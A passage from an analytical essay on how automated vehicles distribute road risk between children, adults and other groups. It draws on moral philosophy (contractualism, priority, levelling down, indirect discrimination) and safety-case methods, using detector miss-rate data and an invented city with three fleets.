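This view is weak because almost anything can count as an "advantage". An operator of Fleet A could argue that children ride in its cars and that fewer of them lose a parent. Hansson presents exchange as only part of a solution, and it does not specify how much benefit is enough. It still requires the operator to name a benefit for the children themselves, and a lower citywide death toll is not one.

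### What each person could accept

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that only personal reasons count, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh one serious complaint. For example, saving one person's life takes priority over sparing any number of people a headache. The assurance test that Porter and colleagues proposed has a similar form, since it depends on whether anyone affected could reasonably object.

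Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, thinks this approach has the advantage that it can explain why people might reasonably accept a risk of a harm that nobody could justify inflicting on them directly. He also finds it difficult to say what "directly" means. The operator of a large fleet, for example, intends no deaths but can predict roughly how many there will be.

Much then depends on whether people judge the risk before or after they know the outcome. Rüger illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. There are three to choose from:

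- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify.

Ex post contractualism judges complaints after the outcome. By then, about 1,000 children given Vaccine 2 are dead, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so this view favours Vaccine 1. Frick judges complaints beforehand, or ex ante. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, against 8 for Vaccine 1. He can therefore justify Vaccine 2 to every child, but not Vaccine 3 to the 1,000 identified children. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

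Ex post contractualism gives little help in choosing a fleet. Someone dies with either Fleet A or Fleet C, so the strongest complaint is equally strong in both cases, and the theory does not allow adding up the deaths.

The ex ante answer depends on what the fleets are compared with. If they are compared with each other, Fleet A exposes each child to 10 in a million more risk, and Fleet C exposes each adult to 10 in a million more. The two groups' complaints balance, unless death is a greater loss for a child. If the fleets are compared with human driving instead, only children have a complaint. Fleet A raises each child's risk by 20 in a million and Fleet C raises it by 10 in a million, so Fleet C is easier to justify.

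Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes what is permissible depend too much on who knows what. He imagines a villain who holds 26 hostages in separate boxes and forces a bystander to choose whether he kills the hostage in the last box or injures the other 25, leaving each at 9.5 on the ten-point scale. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualism requires the bystander to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain kills and 9.52 if he injures, so the ex ante view permits the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque boxes should make any moral difference.

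The same problem arises for a developer who never tests by age. It could tell all two million residents that Fleet A gives them an average risk of 24 in a million, compared with 30 for Fleet C. Only a test by age would give the children their complaint, so the developer would do better not to run one. Frick has a partial reply, because he excuses ignorance only within "justifiable limits on the resources" that people can be expected to spend on finding out more. Labelling pedestrians by age is cheap compared with developing a driverless car, so a developer could rarely use this excuse.

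Public health has a version of the same dispute. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He argues that ex ante contractualism captures many intuitions about such cases but may not fit all of them.

### Equality, priority and levelling down

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, distinguishes equality from concern for the worse off. Some egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, but how they compare with other people is irrelevant. He compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down.

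The difference matters if a city replaces Fleet B with Fleet C. Adults' risk stays at 30 in a million and children's rises from 15 to 30. Six more children die each year and nobody gains, but the inequality disappears. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that the change is an improvement in one way. This is the levelling-down objection. In Parfit's example, egalitarians would have to accept that blinding the sighted is good in one way, even if it doesn't help the blind.

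Most egalitarians reply that they value people's welfare as well as equality, so they too would reject Fleet C overall. Parfit thinks this doesn't answer the objection, because it is hard to believe that the change would be good in any way. Parfit (2012) repeats that a theory's reasons can be implausible even when its final verdicts are acceptable. Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection.

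A different kind of egalitarian avoids it. On this view, inequality is objectionable when it involves injustice, so we may have reason to remove it only by helping the people who are worse off. That would be a reason to make Fleet A safer for children, but not to replace Fleet B with Fleet C. This position seems more defensible when the harm is death.

The Priority View can also favour extra protection for children. Thomas Nagel, whose argument Parfit discusses, applies priority to whole lives, and a child who dies has had much less life than an adult who dies. Suppose a child's death counts w times as much as an adult's. The weighted totals are:

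Fleet A: 32 + 16w

Fleet B: 48 + 6w

Fleet C: 48 + 12w

Fleet B is better than Fleet A if w is greater than 1.6, and Fleet C is better than Fleet A only if w is greater than 4. The Priority View doesn't determine w, and Parfit concedes that people have to use their judgement. But the break-even values make the disagreement easier to discuss. Many people might count a child's death as twice as bad as an adult's, but fewer would count it as five times as bad.

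John Rawls went further in protecting the worst off. He argued that people choosing a social order without any idea of their likely position in it would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. Maximin favours Fleet C over Fleet A because the highest group risk is 30 in a million in Fleet C and 40 in a million in Fleet A. But it would also favour, over Fleet A, a fleet that gave everyone a risk of 39 in a million. That fleet would kill 78 people a year, 30 more than Fleet A, to reduce each child's risk by one in a million.

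A follower of Rawls could reply that Rawls proposed maximin for choosing a whole social order, not for choosing between cars. His argument also assumes that people do not know the odds, whereas anyone can look up what share of a city's residents are children. Hansson doubts that either Rawls's or Harsanyi's imagined choice helps with real risks, because the uncertainty people actually face is rarely about who they are.

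### Equity in public risk

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney treated fairness as a mathematical condition. His *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) starts from a preference for balancing risks between individuals when other things are equal. The usual measures, average risk per person and expected number of deaths, do not reflect this preference.

Suppose one of two people will certainly die and the other is safe. Now suppose instead that each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but someone who prefers the even split accepts a one-in-four chance that both people die in return for a one-in-four chance that neither does. Keeney proved that anyone who has this preference, and who values outcomes by the number of deaths, must be "risk prone", meaning that they prefer a gamble on the number of deaths to a fixed number with the same average. Being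 risk prone in this sense conflicts with a wish to avoid catastrophes.

The two-person example holds the expected number of deaths constant, so it doesn't address the conflict between equity and saving the most lives, and it gives no reason to accept 12 extra deaths with Fleet C. If deaths are independent, any measure that depends only on the number of deaths and treats fewer as better will favour Fleet A. Equity can outweigh saving more lives only if the distribution of individual risk matters separately from the number of deaths.

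Keeney's condition soon met two difficulties. One came from *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), in which Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott asked people to compare the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent risk of 1/N for each person. Most respondents showed an aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equity. This aversion is relevant to a fleet because every car may run the same software, so one bad update could endanger many people at once.

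The other difficulty, which the philosopher John Broome raised and *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* reports, is that Keeney's concept is unsuitable for anyone who cares about fairness before the outcome. If a coin toss decides which of two people will die, each has a 50% risk. A measure based on the number of deaths gives the coin toss the same score as killing a victim chosen in advance. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, responded by defining fairness of the process separately from fairness of the eventual deaths.

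### Does the cause of a gap matter?

Children's small size can make them harder to detect, and no developer caused that. But if wheelchair users are missing from a training set, that is because of decisions about whom to film and what to label.

This difference is irrelevant to people who consider inequality bad in itself, but it may be decisive for those who object only to injustice. Parfit imagines that people are about to share some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters the goods unevenly. Nature is not an agent and has not treated anyone unfairly, so on some views nobody has a duty to correct the distribution.

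A gap in road risk always depends partly on the developer's choices. Children are harder to detect because they are shorter, but the developer chooses the camera, the minimum confidence score and the car's speed past a row of parked vans. A developer who knows that its system detects children late and keeps the speed unchanged has chosen to accept the added risk to them.

The law on indirect discrimination deals with decisions of this sort. A rule discriminates indirectly if it treats everyone alike on its face but puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and US statutes prohibit it in areas such as employment and housing, although the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does not. A single minimum confidence score for all pedestrians resembles such a rule, because a minimum that suits adults may discard many correct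 detections of children.

*Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) revives the reasoning of a 1969 American case. The court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept African Americans out of a company's better-paid jobs, but it made an exception for effects that "safety and efficiency require". A car developer would probably rely on the same exception. Lowering the minimum score might help the car detect more children but also make it brake for shadows, which could cause rear-end collisions. If so, the gap in detection may be justified, but the developer would have to show that the trade-off exists and that slowing down would not avoid it.

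Hellman's wider argument concerns past injustice. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), she describes a life insurer that charges a woman more because she is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely to die. The insurer did not abuse her, but by using the abuse as its reason for a higher price, it makes the effects of the abuse worse. Hellman considers this a moral reason against the higher price, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it. It applies even if the insurer has good evidence, but not certainty, that injustice caused the higher risk.

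Hellman also discusses face recognition that works less well for Black people because its training images included few of them. If injustice explains why there were so few, it has made the data less accurate. The cause matters for pedestrian datasets too. Wheelchair users may be missing because nobody thought their safety worth measuring, or because the researchers filmed on a quiet street. Only the first is clearly an injustice. Hellman limits her argument to injustice but leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune, a duty that would cover children's height.

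In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen raises three objections to treating group disadvantages as unjust. First, a disadvantage in one area may be acceptable if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is fair. Second, group averages ignore differences within the group. Third, the claim that indirect discrimination is always unjust would have to rest on a strict egalitarianism that faces the levelling-down objection.

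The point about averages is sound for children, because a tall 14-year-old may be as easy to detect as an adult while a toddler is much harder to detect. But it is a reason to use finer groups, not to return to the average for all pedestrians. Hellman's argument also avoids the third objection because it depends on an earlier wrong, not on equality for its own sake.

The cause of a gap in detection errors between groups affects what a developer owes people, but it probably matters less than whether the developer could reasonably have avoided the gap. A child hit at 30 km/h is hurt just as badly whether the detector failed for a natural reason or because of missing data. But missing data has an obvious remedy, so the developer has a weaker excuse for not fixing it.

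### Pedestrians and passengers

Pedestrians, unlike passengers, do not choose to be exposed to a driverless car. HSE makes a similar distinction by setting an upper limit for risks imposed on the public that is ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that when a collision is unavoidable, the car's user should by default bear more of the risk than an innocent outsider. In one of his examples, Jerry's well-maintained car goes out of control and can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or take Jerry into a ravine. Jerry has done nothing blameworthy, but he chose an activity he knew could endanger others, and Janey did not. Kauppinen suggests that the car could decide by lottery, with perhaps a four-in-five chance of risking Jerry's life and a one-in-five chance of risking Janey's.

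Kauppinen finds support in Scanlon's idea that people have a weaker complaint about a danger if they had a real opportunity to avoid it. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object that the user of a car that crashes has behaved exactly like every other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame, but somebody still has to bear the risk, and it is fairer if the person whose choice created it does.

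Responsibility for the risk varies among both passengers and pedestrians. Kauppinen accepts that people bear less responsibility, or none, when their alternatives would be unreasonably burdensome. A blind passenger with no other way to get to work has a stronger complaint than someone out for a drive, and a child in the back seat did not choose to be there. Some pedestrians create danger themselves. In another of his examples, three men racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. Kauppinen thinks the driver should not swerve into a man on the footpath to save them, even though three people may die instead of one.

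Children who run into the road are not much like those three men. The girl in the Santa Monica collision was nine, and adults don't hold a nine-year-old fully responsible for misjudging traffic. Kauppinen also doubted that automated vehicles would soon be able to tell recklessness from an innocent mistake, so a car should not treat a child's sudden crossing as a reason to protect the child less.

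Commercial pressure favours passengers because they are the customers. Brian Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), doubts that firms will follow ethical restrictions that reduce their profits, since they usually base their decisions on what consumers want. If most of the children killed by Fleet A were pedestrians and most of the extra adults killed by Fleet C were passengers, Kauppinen's argument would count in favour of Fleet C.

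### Several principles in one cost function

Software can combine these positions. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a program that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The program sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no better one exists. It then picks the path that scores best on risk and, normally, comfort and travel time.

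The cost of risk is:

J = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- J_B is the average risk to the road users the car has detected, so reducing it reduces total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, which represents equality.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, which represents maximin. Because it ignores probability, the program raises it to a power of at least 1, which makes it smaller.
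- J_R is a discount for risks to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M determine how much each principle counts. Suppose one path gives a passenger a risk of 1 in a million and a pedestrian a risk of 5 in a million, while another gives both a risk of 4 in a million. The average rises from 3 to 4, but the difference falls from 4 to 0. Suppose also that all weights are equal, that nobody is responsible, and that the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths. The average and the difference then add up to 7 for the first path and 4 for the second, so the car takes the second path, which is more equal but has a higher total risk.

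A path that gave both people a risk of 5 would score 5, which is also better than 7, but it would make the passenger less safe without helping the pedestrian. This is called levelling down, and it can happen with any number of road users. With n of them, adding one unit to the safest person's risk raises J_B by 1/n but lowers J_E by 2/n. If the score uses only these two terms, w_E must be no more than half of w_B to prevent levelling down.

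Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights when they tested the program in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which considered only the risk to the automated car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the program greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car compared with the selfish planner. The risk to the car was similar under both, so the simulations showed no sign of widespread levelling down. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks because a collision hurts them more.

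The accident results from the simulation were less conclusive. Total harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

Their planner would do little about unequal detection. A child whom the detector misses adds nothing to J_B or J_E, so the car plans as if the child were not there. The risk estimates cover uncertainty about where detected people will move, but not uncertainty about whether the detector has missed someone. The harm model deliberately leaves out age, in line with the advice of ethics committees, so it cannot represent the greater frailty of an elderly pedestrian.

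The responsibility discount could even create a new gap. It reduces the weight of a risk if the collision would happen somewhere the person could not lawfully be. It might therefore apply to a wheelchair user forced into the road by a missing kerb ramp. If the missing ramp is unjust, a direct effect of that injustice would become a reason to protect her less, which is what Hellman means by compounding it. The simulations did not test the discount, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The planner does give motorists a small share of responsibility for driving something heavy and fast, which helps pedestrians.

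### Four tests that disagree

These views suggest four ways to restrict or rank unequal risks. The table applies them to the three fleets. The limits are invented, and the last column gives a child's death three times the weight of an adult's.

| | Each group's risk at most 35 per million | No group worse off than with human drivers | Gap of at most 10 per million | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
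| Fleet A | Fails | Fails | Fails | 80 |
| Fleet B | Passes | Passes | Fails | 66 |
| Fleet C | Passes | Fails | Passes | 84 |

A cap on each group's risk resembles a right that applies above a certain probability, and it raises the same problem of where to set the threshold. With a cap of 50 per million, all three fleets would pass.

The rule that no group may become worse off fits Hansson's fair exchange, but it can lead to many more deaths. If Fleet B did not exist, the rule would rule out both Fleet A and Fleet C and leave the roads to human drivers, who kill 40 more people a year than Fleet A. It would also allow a fleet that reduced each group's risk by only one in a million, which would lower deaths from 88 to 86 a year.

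Fleet C is better than Fleet B only under the limit on gaps, which doesn't count the six additional children who die in Fleet C. If the limit applies to the ratio of the risks, it also can't distinguish Fleet A, where children have twice the risk of adults, from Fleet B, where adults have twice the risk of children. A large gap is a good reason to investigate a system, but closing the gap is a poor goal unless the group at greater risk becomes safer.

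Giving extra weight to children's deaths always produces a ranking of the fleets. Fleet C never comes first, because Fleet B is as safe for adults and safer for children. Either Fleet A or Fleet B comes first, and the order of these two switches at a weight of 1.6.

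## How can a safety case make and support claims about groups?

A developer can address groups of people in three places in a safety case. The developer can treat "child" as a condition in the hazard analysis, like rain or darkness, make a fairness claim alongside the safety claim, or include a separate risk acceptance criterion for each group in the top claim. The choice affects which problems a reviewer is likely to notice.

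### Children as a condition in the hazard analysis

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an autonomous shuttle bus in a pedestrian area. It advises engineers to list children and adults as separate elements of the operating domain, because the single element "people" could hide differences that affect safety. Similarly, engineers include rain in a hazard analysis because they know that cameras work less well in it.

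Engineers then combine each element with a driving situation and a decision by the system. One hazardous scenario might be that a car keeps its speed as it approaches a crossing with a child on it. Engineers compare what is on the road with what the system has registered, so they can distinguish a car that missed the child from one that detected her and drove on. They can also rate severity by who is hit. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a collision with an indoor robot that would bruise an adult could break a small child's bones.

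This design helps engineers find causes and consequences that a miss rate leaves out, such as a parked van that hides a child until the last moment. But listing a condition does not set a limit for it. An engineer can list "child, half hidden, 40 metres away", record a high miss rate and still accept the system because the total risk is low. Engineers also tend to list only the conditions they expect to matter. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss people seen from the side more often than people facing away, which few engineers would have guessed.

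The main drawback is the number of combinations. Five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and three degrees of obstruction make 60 combinations, and adding two age groups and three categories of mobility aid makes 360. Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail can make the analysis intractable, so a developer would have to merge combinations that tests show to be alike.

### Would requirements on the data reveal the gap?

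Gauerhof and colleagues show how a requirement on a vehicle can lead to requirements on a detector and its data. They start with the requirement that a car driving on British roads in daylight must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. To stop comfortably, the car has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres away and locate them to within 50 centimetres. The detector may miss each pedestrian in at most one frame in five.

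The images must therefore include a "sufficient range of pedestrians", by which Gauerhof and colleagues mean a defined range of ages, sizes, group sizes, gaits and poses. The data must also be balanced, with no relevant class or feature under-represented.

JAAD, a public set of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe, met only some of these requirements. It included children but lacked people with disabilities, people with different skin colours and anyone running. Most of the pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres. Checking the dataset against the requirements revealed several missing groups without anyone measuring a miss rate.

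Dataset requirements would be less reliable at exposing the gap for children. A dataset can contain children of every size while the detector still misses a quarter of the children. The balance requirement would help if the developer counted age as a relevant feature. With equal numbers of children and adults in the test images, Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate would be 15.8% instead of 5.75%, which would exceed a limit of 10%. However, this average would no longer estimate how many people the detector misses on an ordinary street, so the developer would need both figures.

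Read strictly, the one-in-five rule protects children too, because it applies to every pedestrian. But no real detector will meet it every time, so the developer has to decide what share of sequences may break it. If misses were independent from frame to frame, Cascade R-CNN would break the rule for 40% of children and 2.4% of adults, or 3.5% of all pedestrians in Li and colleagues' mix. It would therefore pass a 5% tolerance set for pedestrians as a whole but fail the same tolerance set for children alone. Gauerhof and colleagues did not test their own detector against the rule because they had no software set up to do so.

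They did measure miss rates by height in the image. These are averages over settings that allow different numbers of false boxes.

| Height in image (pixels) | Miss rate, unobstructed | Miss rate, more than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.8% | 62.2% |
| 75–100 | 20.2% | 36.5% |
| 100–200 | 8.0% | 25.7% |

An adult 1.76 metres tall who appears 110 pixels tall falls in the bottom row. A child 1.1 metres tall at the same distance appears 69 pixels tall and falls in the top row, where the miss rate is almost six times as high. Gauerhof and colleagues did not report results by age, but a reviewer could have predicted a large gap between adults and children from this table. The calculation assumes that only height in the image matters, so it would be a reason to test children separately but could not replace those tests.

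### A separate claim about fairness

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander propose a template whose top claim is that the vehicle behaves in an ethically appropriate way for its environment. The developer must state an ethical position, show that it fits legal and social norms, translate it into design requirements and provide evidence that the vehicle meets them. The template also includes claims about the engineers' professional conduct and about new behaviour that might later conflict with the ethical position.

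The translation uses "risk profiles", which describe whose risk or what kind of risk the developer will reduce first. Menon and Alexander describe ten, and three of them bear directly on groups:

- An exposure profile gives priority to a chosen group, such as children.
- Fairness in improvement aims to reduce everyone's risk by a similar amount compared with human drivers.
- Fairness in outcome aims for a similar level of risk for everyone, by reducing the highest risks first.

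A developer who wants to avoid harming children might choose an exposure profile and then buy sensors that are better at detecting children. The developer's motive can be self-interested. In one of Menon and Alexander's examples, the developer is worried about the reputational damage of being the first to injure a child. Menon and Alexander deliberately allow such motives in the template so that reviewers can see them.

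A developer can meet a fairness claim and still make children less safe. In the invented city, Fleet C gives adults and children the same risk, 30 in a million, which is the result that fairness in outcome aims for, but children's risk under human drivers was 20 in a million. Fleet B makes both groups safer but achieves neither kind of fairness, since it reduces adults' risk by 20 in a million and children's by 5.

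PRAISE, the template by Porter and colleagues, covers more than injuries. Its central "justice argument" is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably, by which they mean in a way that takes existing injustices into account. They apply the template to an imagined robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to destinations within a five-mile-wide area.

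The developer first lists the affected groups: passengers, other people in the area (such as pedestrians and residents), workers, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. The developer then records what each group gains in a benefits table. Passengers might get cheaper and more convenient travel, and pedestrians might get safer streets and cleaner air. Each entry needs evidence of how likely and important the benefit is.

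A second table records remaining risks, including injury, anxiety, loss of privacy, and bias against pedestrians if the training images do not represent the people in the area. Porter and colleagues put this bias under the principle of avoiding harm instead of justice because it is more practical to address there and because discrimination can be a source of harm even when no harm follows. A third table covers autonomy, for example whether people nearby could stop a malfunctioning car.

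The justice argument compares the three tables in steps. The developer first looks for unacceptable combinations of roles. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for minimal benefit must receive more benefit or some other compensation. If pedestrians gain nothing from the robotaxis, the developer has to change the service. Porter and colleagues assume that using the system would be unacceptable if the developer can't solve the problem.

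Next, the developer checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. The cars might be inaccessible to disabled passengers, or low-income residents might have to travel further to find affordable transport. This step could also cover wheelchair users' higher death rate with human drivers.

Finally, a multidisciplinary team and representatives of the affected groups discuss the distribution that remains. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until everyone can endorse it without making an unpalatable compromise. In the robotaxi example, they might agree to the service if the operating area is changed to protect vulnerable pedestrians, the council publishes air-quality data, and taxi drivers receive retraining. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent participant, such as an ethicist, so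 that the richest parties don't dominate.

This could miss a gap for children, depending on how the tables group people into rows. Pedestrians and residents share a row in the example, and that row could show a safety benefit even if children's risk doubled. If children had their own row, they would have to benefit in some way, but cleaner air might count as that benefit. PRAISE doesn't set a numerical limit on any group's risk, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to define methods of measurement. PRAISE's strength is finding problems that no detector test would reveal, such as a taxi service that endangers wheelchair users but won't carry them. It also takes a great deal of time, because the affected people have to take part.

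### A limit for each group in the top claim

The third design makes acceptance depend on each group's risk. Koopman (2024) describes safety as "multi-constraint satisfaction rather than risk optimization". In a safety case built this way, a very good result for adults cannot compensate for a bad one for children.

The developer has to choose the groups before testing. Koopman and Widen suggest that road workers, people with sensory or mobility impairments, children, elderly people, people with darker skin and people in distinctive ethnic clothing may all be vulnerable to a transfer of risk. A group left off the list is counted only in the average, as is any combination of groups, such as children in wheelchairs, that has no limit of its own. Each limit needs separate evidence, which is hard to collect for small groups. It also needs a human baseline, which may not exist.

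Koopman and Widen expect people to object to a recognisable pattern of losses that the developer could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm falls. A safety case could therefore commit the developer to searching collisions and near misses for such patterns, whether or not they match a group on the list. This search could identify some of the groups missing from the list.

A safety case for an AI component can combine two kinds of acceptance criterion, a fixed limit and ALARP. If the fixed limit were the only criterion, a developer could stop improving the system once it met the limit, even if further improvement cost almost nothing. ALARP alone would let a developer argue that a poor detector was acceptable because nobody knew how to build a better one.

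To show that the detector meets the limit, the developer needs to test it on images that were not used to develop it. To support the ALARP claim, the developer needs records of which improvements the engineers tried, how much each one helped and why they stopped. For children, the developer needs a separate test result and a record of attempts to reduce the risk to them in particular. If engineers have tried everything practicable and the car still exceeds the children's limit, it should not operate in that setting.

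### What the industry standard asks for

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate the safety argument. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, each clause contains a requirement followed by "prompt elements", which remind developers of things they might overlook. A prompt about a group of road users can therefore lead a developer to consider that group without setting a limit on the risk to it.

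The scope, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, mentions the broad classes of occupants, pedestrians and other road users among the people who can contribute to risk. It also covers changes over the vehicle's lifetime in the types of objects on the road and in their behaviour, which could include a new design of wheelchair.

Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering that the company's top claim was that its vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". A claim worded this way does not specify for whom the vehicles are safe. Beuse also said that nobody could design a vehicle from UL 4600 alone, since its purpose is to make the developer build a structured argument.

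ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083, on the design and testing of automated driving systems, are also relevant. A developer who cites any of these documents to support a claim about children should identify the clause that requires evidence about children and supply that evidence. A reviewer could not determine from a general statement of conformance how often the car detects children late.

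### A worked argument for children at crossings

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless cars through the invented city by day at up to 50 km/h. Human drivers there kill 20 in every million children a year. The developer sets a limit of 10 in a million and allocates a quarter of it, 2.5 in a million, to marked crossings. If a child crosses in front of an automated car 380 times a year, the risk of death per crossing can be at most 1 in 152 million.

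The developer allocates half of this risk to late detection and half to errors after the car has detected the child in time. If one late detection in ten leads to a collision, and one such collision in ten is fatal, each late detection carries a 1% chance of death. The car must therefore detect a child late in no more than one of every 3 million crossings.

The top claim would be "At marked crossings, a child's risk of death is at most 1 in 152 million per crossing and is as low as reasonably practicable." The context would specify daylight, wet or dry roads and a maximum speed of 50 km/h. It would define children as people under 13 and require separate results for three height ranges, because a toddler is much harder to detect than a tall 12-year-old. It would define a detection as late if ordinary braking could no longer stop the car before the crossing.

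The table gives the claims beneath the top claim, evidence that could support each, and a finding that would defeat it.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests include the kinds of children who use these crossings | Counts and video from a sample of crossings at different times of day | Many children arrive on scooters, but none of the test children do |
| The car detects a child late in at most 1 in 3 million crossings | Tracked video, track tests with child-sized dummies, and recorded encounters on the road | Late detections exceed the limit in any height range |
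| The sensors rarely miss the same child together | Counts of simultaneous misses by camera and lidar | Both regularly miss children behind the same type of railing |
| The car can stop in the distance assumed | Brake tests with worn tyres on wet roads | The car needs more distance than the definition of "late" allows |
| The car gives way to children it has detected | Simulations and supervised driving | The car stops, then moves off while a child is still crossing |
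| A late detection has at most a 1% chance of killing a child | Simulations of collisions and data on injuries at different speeds | The car usually hits children faster than the simulations assumed |
| No further reasonably practicable measure would reduce children's risk | A record of each measure considered, with its benefit and cost | A cheap measure, such as driving more slowly near schools, is missing from the record |
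| The other claims remain true in service | Near misses per encounter with children, checked after every software update | Near misses with children rise after an update while the overall rate falls |

The claim about late detection is the hardest to support, because few developers will have recorded enough encounters with children to test it directly. The rest would have to combine several kinds of evidence and justify the assumptions connecting them. A miss rate from still images can be a useful warning, but it does not show whether the detector keeps missing the same children from frame to frame.

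The last column works best if the developer fills it in before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to reinterpret a bad result, for example by deciding that children on scooters belong to another category. When a finding defeats a claim, the developer should restrict the car's operation until there is new evidence, and should not raise the limit in the claim, because that would make the argument valid again without making children safer.

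### Ways to reduce a group's risk

The obvious remedy for a detector that misses children is to train it on more images of them. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest making some of these artificially, for instance by masking part of a pedestrian to imitate an obstruction. They caution that artificial images must look very much like real ones, and they prefer new filming when the data lacks a type of crossing. The developer has to retest every group after extra training because its effects are hard to predict. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' experiment, it narrowed one posture gap and widened another.

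Worst-group training minimises the highest group error, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error, which gives a small group little weight. In practice, it keeps increasing the weight of whichever group the detector currently handles worst. Suppose this produced a detector that missed 15% of children and 8% of adults, compared with Cascade R-CNN's 26.57% and 5.12%. On Li and colleagues' images, it would miss 68 fewer children and 562 more adults. That could still be worthwhile if most of the extra misses were brief or far away, but it could also raise the total number of injuries. The method may also achieve little when a large network already fits its few training images of children almost perfectly but fails on new ones.

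Lowering the minimum confidence score takes no new training and should help the car detect more children, but Menon and Alexander point out that a more sensitive detector may make the car brake for "phantom" objects. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an unnecessary stop at a roundabout that causes a rear-end collision.

Whether lowering the minimum score is worthwhile depends on how often each type of error causes an injury. Suppose that over a million kilometres, a lower score prevents one late detection of a child but causes 20 needless hard stops. Assume also that one late detection in ten leads to a collision, and half of those collisions seriously injure the child, while one hard stop in a hundred leads to a rear-end collision, and 5% of those cause a serious injury. The lower score then prevents 0.05 serious injuries and causes 0.01. It would do more harm than good only if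 it caused more than 100 hard stops. A developer could improve this trade-off by programming the car to slow down gently after an uncertain detection and brake hard only after a confident one.

Driving more slowly can reduce children's risk without changing the detector at all. Suppose a car detects an adult at 32 metres but a child of 1.1 metres only at 20 metres, when she appears as tall in the image. At the comfortable braking rate that Gauerhof and colleagues assume, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs 25 metres to stop. It would stop 7 metres short of the adult but reach the child. Because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, the highest speed from which the car could stop in 20 metres is:

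60 km/h × √(20 / 25) = 54 km/h

To stop 7 metres short of the child as well, the car would have to travel at about 43 km/h. The gap in detection distance would still be 12 metres, but the child would have the same margin that the adult had at 60 km/h. This calculation leaves out the software's reaction time. Lower speeds also help when a child is behind a parked car, where no sensor can detect them early.

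The developer can also exclude places or times from the operating domain. Gauerhof and colleagues mention that a developer might exclude night and snow, provided that something prevents the car from driving itself in those conditions. A street outside a school could similarly be excluded from 8 to 9 in the morning. The car would need up-to-date information about term dates and early closing, and a safe plan for when it is already on the street as the exclusion begins.

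However, a developer cannot exclude a group of people from the operating domain. An operating domain "without children" would assume that no children walk on public streets, and the developer could not make that true. Gauerhof and colleagues simplify their example by assuming that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. This leaves out cases such as a child running out between parked cars, so their argument would need further work to support a claim about ordinary streets.

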